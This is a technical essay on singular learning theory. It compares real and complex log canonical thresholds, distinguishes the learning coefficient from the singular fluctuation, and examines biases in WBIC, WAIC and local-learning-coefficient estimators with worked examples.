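The function with the sixth powers is a case of an example by Saito. In the chart it becomes

u⁴((1 + v² + w²)² + u²(1 + v⁶ + w⁶)).

The sixth powers are negligible for small real parameters, but they are the leading term at complex points where 1 + v² + w² = 0. Blowing up the set where both u and 1 + v² + w² vanish gives exponent 6 in K and 3 in the Jacobian factor, so the ratio is (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3. The sixth powers raise the complex threshold from 1/2 to 2/3 but leave λ unchanged.

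For x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴, the complex threshold happens to equal the real one. The chart gives u⁴(1 + v⁴ + w⁴). Over the complex numbers, u has ratio 3/4 and the bracket, with exponent 1, has ratio 1, so the minimum is 3/4.

### Complex theorems that fail for λ

Several textbook theorems about complex thresholds don't hold for real ones. For example, when a polynomial varies with a parameter t, the complex threshold at a special value of t is never larger than at nearby values. Jaudon shows that the real threshold lacks this property. One of his families is x² + y² + z² + tz, whose real threshold at the origin is 3/2 when t = 0 but 1 for every other t.

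Completing the square turns this family into x² + y² + (z + t/2)² − t²/4. In shifted coordinates, it therefore describes the model with mean x² + y² + z² when the true mean is t²/4. The true parameters form a sphere with λ = 1/2 if the true mean is positive, and a single point with λ = 3/4 if it is 0. Someone applying the complex theorem would expect λ to be no higher in the degenerate case, where the true mean is 0.

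Fixing one variable at zero never raises the complex threshold at the origin, but it can raise the real one. Jaudon uses the function x² + y² + z² + w³, whose real threshold rises from 1 to 3/2 when w is fixed at 0. If this function is the mean of a normal model with true mean 0, then K is a multiple of its square, so λ is 1/2 with w free and 3/4 with w = 0. Removing w raises the learning coefficient because negative values of w can cancel the sum of squares. The true parameters therefore form a three-dimensional surface when w is free, but a single point when it is fixed.

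### The real threshold is never smaller

For the same polynomial, the real threshold is at least as large as the complex one. Saito and Jaudon both derive this from a resolution whose blow-ups are given by real equations. Such a resolution produces a list of sets on which K vanishes, each with a ratio (h + 1)/N, where N is its exponent in K. The complex threshold is the smallest ratio on the list. The real threshold is the smallest ratio among only the sets that contain a real point, so it can't be lower.

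Using the complex threshold as λ never overstates the penalty and often understates it. A complex threshold from the literature is still useful as a lower bound on λ, and if a single chart gives an upper bound equal to it, that value is exactly λ.

The real and complex thresholds agree if every set in the list has a real point. For x²y², the sets are x = 0 and y = 0, and both thresholds are 1/2. For the cusp, K = (y² − x³)², the three blow-ups are at real points and the transformed curve 1 − q = 0 has real points, so both thresholds are 5/12. Kosta and Windisch prove the criterion in general. For the multiplicities to agree as well, they require that whenever some of these sets meet at a complex point, the same sets, and no others, meet at a real point.

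The real and complex thresholds are equal if every set has a real point, but they can also be equal when one doesn't. For x² + y², the set 1 + v² = 0 has no real point, but its ratio is 1, the same as the ratio for u, so omitting it changes m but not the threshold.

Kosta and Windisch use their criterion to show that the real and complex pairs agree for every product of real linear forms. For instance, xy(x − y) has threshold 2/3 over both the real and complex numbers.

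I found no public case of a learner using the complex value as λ, but Example 5.7 of the same paper contains the opposite mistake, giving the real threshold of x² + y² + z², which is 3/2, as the complex threshold too. The example correctly reduces the polynomial to the local form x²y, with Jacobian factor x², at the complex points where the second factor vanishes. The paper's formula then gives the ratios 3/2 for x and 1 for y, so the complex threshold is 1, as Jaudon states. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem on linear forms, because x² + y² + z² isn't a product of linear forms.

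### Replacing K by a set of functions

A learner who has only complex tools can sometimes still get λ by using the functions that K is built from. For the regular model these are x, y and z. The complex threshold of a set of functions uses the sum of their squared absolute values,

|x|² + |y|² + |z|²,

which vanishes only at the origin even when the variables are complex. In contrast to x² + y² + z², no cancellation is possible. The set has complex threshold 3, which is half its real dimension of 6, and halving 3 under Lin's convention for sets gives λ = 3/2.

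This repair works for every regular model. Jaudon states that when the common zeros of the functions form a smooth set with real points, both thresholds equal the set's codimension. (The definition requires the functions to describe the set to first order, so {x, y, z} qualifies and {x², y², z²} doesn't.) For d regular parameters the codimension is d, so λ = d/2.

The repair fails for the model with mean x² + y² + z². The mean is one number, so the set contains only that function, which vanishes on a complex surface. Its complex threshold is 1, and halving gives 1/2 again. Adding more functions from the same ideal doesn't help, because the threshold depends only on the ideal. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* points this out for the real case.

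When K is a sum of squares f₁² + … + f_r², the complex threshold of K is at most half the complex threshold of the set {f₁, …, f_r}, which is at most λ. The first inequality holds because |K| ≤ |f₁|² + … + |f_r|², so the complex region where K is small contains the region where all the fᵢ are small. Half the set's threshold is therefore a lower bound on λ at least as good as the one from K. For the regular model, the three numbers are 1, 3/2 and 3/2. For the model with mean x² + y² + z², they are 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4.

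### What software computes

In 2010 Lin wrote that no programs existed for computing real log canonical thresholds, but programs now exist for some classes of polynomials. The SageMath program by Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues computes the real threshold of any polynomial in two variables. Kosta and Windisch provide SageMath code that computes the threshold and multiplicity for products of linear forms. Neither program covers x² + y² + z².

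The code for linear forms computes the complex threshold and multiplicity, which equal the real ones when all the coefficients are real. It also accepts complex coefficients. If a learner factors x² + y² into x + iy and x − iy and enters those, the formula gives threshold 1 and multiplicity 2, but the real multiplicity is 1.

For other polynomials, a learner is likely to use the computer algebra system Macaulay2. The `lct` command in its BernsteinSato package computes the complex threshold, so its correct output for x² + y² + z² is 1. Kosta and Windisch timed the command on xy²z²(x + y + z), and it took 4.67 seconds. Their own code took about 0.02 seconds and also returned the multiplicity.

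*Software for multiplier ideals* (2013) describes another Macaulay2 package, which computes complex thresholds and a longer list of related numbers. One of its examples is the polynomial (x² − y²)(x² − z²)(y² − z²)z, which vanishes on seven planes and has complex threshold 3/7. The planes are all real, so the real threshold is also 3/7. A normal model with this polynomial as its mean and true mean 0 has λ = 3/14.

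Some of the algebra behind these programs can narrow down λ. The b-function of K is the polynomial b(s) of lowest degree for which some differential operator turns K^(s+1) into b(s)K^s. For K = x² + y² + z², the Laplacian, which is the sum of the second derivatives, turns K^(s+1) into

4(s + 1)(s + 3/2)K^s.

The largest root of the b-function is minus the complex threshold, here −1. Saito proves that minus the real threshold is also a root, here −3/2. A program that lists every root will therefore include −λ, but it may not be the largest.

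For K = (x² + y² + z²)², applying the Laplacian twice to K^(s+1) gives (4s + 2)(4s + 3)(4s + 4)(4s + 5)K^s. The b-function divides the polynomial in s, so λ is 1/2, 3/4, 1 or 5/4. The upper bound λ ≤ 3/4 leaves only 1/2 and 3/4.

The b-function doesn't determine which of these two is λ. A second normal model has mean xy + z² and true mean 0. Replacing x by x + iy and y by x − iy turns xy + z² into x² + y² + z², so the two K's have the same b-function and the same complex threshold, 1/2. But xy + z² vanishes on a real cone of codimension 1, so λ = 1/2 for that model, while λ = 3/4 for the model with mean x² + y² + z². Jaudon uses the same pair of polynomials to show that the real threshold can distinguish real surfaces that become identical over the complex numbers. A program that uses only properties preserved by complex changes of variables therefore can't return the correct λ for both models.

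## Confusing the learning coefficient with the singular fluctuation

Besides the learning coefficient λ, singular learning theory has the singular fluctuation ν. A learner may compute λ correctly but substitute it for ν in a formula, or may measure ν and report it as λ.

Both constants describe the posterior distribution over parameters. Let V be the sum, over the n data points X_i, of the variance of log p(X_i|w) when w is drawn from the posterior. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, calls V the functional variance and defines the singular fluctuation ν as half the limit of V's expected value as n grows.

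Suppose the model is normal with mean w and variance 1, the true mean is 0, and the prior is flat. If the data have average x̄, the posterior is normal with mean x̄ and variance 1/n. To leading order, log p(X_i|w) varies with w as (X_i − x̄)(w − x̄), which has posterior variance (X_i − x̄)²/n. The sum of these variances over i is the sample variance, which tends to 1, and ν is half that limit, so ν = 1/2. The learning coefficient is also 1/2. With d parameters, both constants equal d/2 whenever the model is regular and contains the true distribution, so testing a formula on such a model can't show which of the two belongs in it.

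λ and ν can differ even in a regular model if the model doesn't contain the true distribution. If the data in this example have variance 4 while the model still assumes variance 1, the excess loss over the best parameter is still w²/2, so λ = 1/2, but V tends to 4 and ν = 2. In general, ν for such a model is half the trace of IJ⁻¹, where I is the covariance matrix of the derivatives of the log-likelihood and J is the Hessian of the expected loss. Watanabe's 2010 paper omits the half from this formula in one place, though its other equations require it.

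### Bayes and Gibbs errors

Both constants also appear in formulas for prediction error, and which formula applies depends on how the learner predicts. Bayes prediction uses the model's distribution averaged over the posterior. Gibbs prediction uses the model at a single parameter drawn from the posterior, and its error is the average over such draws. Either error can be measured on new data (generalization) or on the data that produced the posterior (training). All four errors are relative to the true distribution, so the entropy of the data has already been subtracted.

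*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) proves formulas for the expected value of each, for a posterior that raises the likelihood to a power β, called the inverse temperature. The ordinary posterior has β = 1, and a smaller β spreads the posterior out. At a general β, the singular fluctuation is defined as ν(β) = (β/2) times the limit of the expected V.

| Error, times n | β = 1 | Any β | Regular, 18 parameters, β = 1 | Tanh network, β = 1 |
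|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes generalization | λ | (λ − ν)/β + ν | 9 | 5.6 |
| Bayes training | λ − 2ν | (λ − ν)/β − ν | −9 | −10.2 |
| Gibbs generalization | λ + ν | λ/β + ν | 18 | 13.5 |
| Gibbs training | λ − ν | λ/β − ν | 0 | −2.3 |

The last column uses estimates of λ and ν from an experiment in Watanabe's 2010 paper. The model is a network with three inputs, three tanh units and three outputs, so it has 18 weights, but the true function needs only one unit. Watanabe drew 100 data sets of 200 points each, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and sampled the posterior for each. He estimated λ as about 5.6 and ν as about 7.9. The average Bayes errors were 0.0264 on new data and −0.0511 in training, which are 5.3 and −10.2 after multiplying by 200. A training error can be negative because the posterior has adapted to the noise in the training data.

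A learner who mistook ν for λ in this network would calculate a free-energy penalty λ log n of 42 instead of 30. A search found no public example of this mistake.

Two replies to Skalse's criticism of the theory use different formulas, both correct, because they describe different errors. Foré gave the expected error as λ/n, which is the Bayes generalization error. Murfet wrote the Gibbs generalization error as L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the loss. He used it to approximate the test error of a trained network, which also predicts with a single setting of the weights, and said he was ignoring the difference. On his account, explaining why networks generalize well on natural data requires explaining why L₀, λ and ν are all low. In the tanh network, ν is 59% of λ + ν, so using Foré's formula for Gibbs prediction would understate the error by that percentage.

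### The posterior variance for the cubic model

For the normal model with mean w³, true mean 0 and a uniform prior on [−1, 1], we can read the learning coefficient λ = 1/6 directly from the exponents. To find the singular fluctuation ν, we have to average over the sampling noise.

Let s = √n·w³ and ξ = √n·x̄. The noise ξ has a standard normal distribution. The total training loss at w exceeds the total training loss at the true parameter by s²/2 − ξs. Changing the variable from w to s multiplies the density by |s|^(−2/3), so for large n the posterior density of s is proportional to

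|s|^(2λ−1) exp(−s²/2 + ξs), with λ = 1/6.

Watanabe's 2007 proof reduces every singular model to averages of this kind. When there are many true parameters, a random function replaces the single number ξ.

To leading order, log p(X_i|w) varies like X_i s/√n. The sum of the variances therefore tends to the posterior variance of s, and

ν = ½ · (average over ξ of the posterior variance of s).

For the regular model with mean w, the factor |s|^(2λ−1) is 1, and the variance is 1 for every ξ. For the cubic model it depends on ξ:

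| Noise ξ | Posterior mean of s | Posterior variance of s | Average excess training loss, times n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.24 | −1.14 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 1.28 | −3.80 |

Two integrations by parts give the four error formulas for this model. Write ⟨ ⟩ for the posterior average.

1. Integrating over s gives ⟨s²⟩ − ξ⟨s⟩ = 2λ for every ξ.
2. The derivative of ⟨s⟩ with respect to ξ is the posterior variance of s. Since ξ is standard normal, the average of ξ⟨s⟩ over ξ equals the average of that variance, which is 2ν.

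All errors here are multiplied by n. The Gibbs generalization error is ⟨s²⟩/2, which equals λ + ξ⟨s⟩/2 by the first identity and averages to λ + ν. The Gibbs training error is ⟨s²⟩/2 − ξ⟨s⟩, which averages to λ − ν. The two Gibbs errors add up to 2λ for each value of ξ. The Bayes generalization error is ⟨s⟩²/2, which is lower than the Gibbs generalization error by half the variance of s and averages to λ. The Bayes training error is lower than the Gibbs training error by the same amount, so it averages to λ − 2ν.

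The first identity also shows that ν is larger than λ here. The variance of s equals 2λ + ⟨s⟩(ξ − ⟨s⟩). The factor |s|^(−2/3) pulls the mean towards zero, so ⟨s⟩ lies between 0 and ξ, and the variance exceeds 2λ = 1/3 unless ξ = 0. Since ν is half the average variance, it is greater than λ = 1/6.

In this example, the exponent determines the density of s, but computing ν still requires an integral. In other models, even λ and m together don't determine ν. Take the regular model with mean w and true mean 0, with a uniform prior on either [−1, 1] or [0, 1]. In both cases, K = w²/2, λ = 1/2 and m = 1. With the first prior, s has variance 1 and ν = 1/2. The second prior cuts off the negative values of s, which lowers the variance for every ξ, so ν is less than 1/2.

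*A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) describes ν as an invariant whose relation to singularity theory is still unknown. *Dead Directions* (2026) considers and rejects the idea that ν could be a Taylor coefficient of the Fisher information along a training trajectory, because ν is an integral over the rescaled posterior.

### The temperature in estimates of λ

For a network too large to resolve by hand, people estimate λ from posterior samples. Averaging the excess training loss over the ordinary posterior and multiplying by n gives an expected value of λ − ν instead of λ, because this average is the Gibbs training error. The expected value is 0 for every regular model that contains the truth and about −2.3 for Watanabe's tanh network, although λ is always positive.

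This mistake is easy to make in the derivation in Problem 18 of Furman's problem set, *Singular learning theory*. The free energy at inverse temperature β is approximately nβL + λ log(nβ), where L is the training loss at a true parameter. Its derivative with respect to β is the posterior average of the total training loss, which is therefore approximately nL + λ/β. Subtracting nL and multiplying by β gives λ for any β. Furman then asks whether the estimator still needs a particular temperature.

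It does need a small β, because the approximation omits a bounded remainder that also depends on β. The derivative of the remainder is −ν(β) on average. Including it, the estimate has expected value

λ − βν(β).

At β = 1 the error is as large as ν. At β = 1/log n it is ν(β)/log n, which shrinks slowly as n grows. For a regular model with one parameter, the expected estimate is ½(1 − β). With β = 1/log n, this is 0.41 for 200 data points and 0.46 for a million.

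The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe (2012), *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, which defines WBIC as the posterior average of the total training loss at that inverse temperature. There λ/β equals λ log n, the penalty in the free energy, so the average can be used to estimate the free energy without knowledge of λ or the true distribution. Watanabe proves that exactly one inverse temperature makes the average equal to the free energy, and that its product with log n tends to 1.

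The error ν(β)/log n is an average over data sets, and the error on a single data set can be larger. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) expands the average log-likelihood and finds a random term of order 1/√β in addition to λ/β. Multiplying by β turns this term into an error of order √β in λ, or 1/√(log n) at WBIC's temperature.

For the normal model with mean w² and true mean 0, K = w⁴/2, so λ = 1/4. With a million data points and β = 1/log n, the estimate is about 0.17 if ξ = 1 and about 0.31 if ξ = −1. The noise has such a large effect because w² is never negative, so the model can fit a positive sample mean but not a negative one. In the cubic model, w³ takes both signs, the term of order √β vanishes, and the error for a single data set is of order β.

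### Estimators that start from trained weights

The average excess loss needs a reference point, and in practice nobody knows a true parameter. *The Loss Kernel* (2025), a paper on interpreting networks through how their losses vary together, writes the current estimator of the local learning coefficient as

nβ(⟨L_n(w)⟩ − L_n(w*)),

where w* is the trained parameter and the average runs over a posterior confined to its neighbourhood. The formula leaves β open. The estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient* adapts WBIC by confining the posterior in this way and computing the loss on small batches of data.

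The formula uses L_n for the average loss per data point, but the appendix of *The Loss Kernel* defines L_n as the sum over the data. A reader who combines the two gets an estimate n times too large. The appendix also leaves out a factor of n when it defines ν as half the limiting gap between the Bayes errors, so the limit as printed is zero.

Using trained weights as the reference changes the error. If w* minimizes the training loss, its loss is lower than a true parameter's, which raises the estimate. In a regular normal model, this increase exactly offsets the effect of ν, so with one parameter the formula gives 1/2 at every temperature and for every data set. A test on such a model therefore can't detect a wrong temperature. Neither can the software test in the section on factors of two, which averages nK for K = w², because it leaves out the sampling noise.

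The cubic model does reveal the problem. With w* at the minimum, the estimate is

λ + (β/2) ξ(ξ − ⟨s⟩),

which is never below λ. At β = 1 it is 0.46 for ξ = 1 and 0.86 for ξ = 2, compared with the correct 0.17. At β = 1/log n with a million data points, it is 0.19 and 0.26. A smaller β still needs nβ to be large, since otherwise the posterior spreads into regions where K no longer behaves like w⁶.

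### WAIC and the two variances

WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, estimates the Bayes generalization loss. At β = 1, WAIC is the Bayes training loss plus V/n. On average, the training loss contributes (λ − 2ν)/n and V/n contributes 2ν/n, so the ν terms cancel and λ/n remains.

In the experiment with the tanh network, WAIC averaged 0.0278 above the loss of the true distribution, and the generalization error averaged 0.0264. Watanabe's 2007 paper tests an earlier form of the criterion on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs, a true map of rank 3 and 500 data points. With three hidden units, the predicted error from the known λ is 0.0270. Over 25 data sets, the measured error averaged 0.0284 and WAIC averaged 0.0251, each with a standard deviation of about 0.007.

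The correction V tends to 2ν, which is easy to mistake for the effective dimension 2λ. For the tanh network, 2ν is about 15.8 and 2λ is about 11.2. Computing V from samples at β = 1/log n causes a further error, because V then tends to 2ν(β)/β instead of 2ν. For a regular model with one parameter and a million data points, half of V would be about 6.9 instead of 1/2.

The closest published mistake combines an estimator of λ with the definition of ν. Plummer (2025), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, interprets ν as a specific heat, a physical quantity proportional to the variance of a system's total energy. The proof replaces V, the sum of the log-likelihood's posterior variances at each data point, with the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood. The two differ because log-likelihoods at different data points are correlated under the posterior.

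In the regular model with mean w, write w = x̄ + r/√n, where r is standard normal. The log-likelihood at X_i varies like (X_i − x̄)r/√n. The deviations X_i − x̄ sum to zero, so these terms cancel over the whole dataset and leave −r²/2, which has variance 1/2. The separate variances sum to 1. Plummer's identity would therefore give ν = 1/4, although he correctly states that ν is d/2 for regular models. His experiments use the sum of the separate variances, so the error does not affect his estimates of ν.

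Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, call β² times the posterior variance of the total log likelihood, at β = 1/log n, the Imai estimator of λ. At β = 1, this variance equals neither λ nor ν exactly in a singular model. Watanabe's 2010 formulas imply that its expected value is λ + ν′(1), where ν′ is the derivative of ν(β). He estimated ν′(1) as about 3.6 for the tanh network, so the variance of the total is about 9.2, compared with 15.8 for V.

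Hayashi and colleagues also derive how the two criteria are related on average:

n·WAIC = WBIC − λ(log n − 1) + ν(1/log n).

WBIC lies λ log n − ν(1/log n) above the total training loss at a true parameter, so the right side leaves λ. In principle, samples at β = 1/log n are then enough to compute both WAIC and WBIC, with the Imai estimator supplying λ. But the log n factor multiplies the estimator's error, so the resulting estimate of n·WAIC has an error of order √(log n), which grows with n while the λ term in n·WAIC stays fixed.
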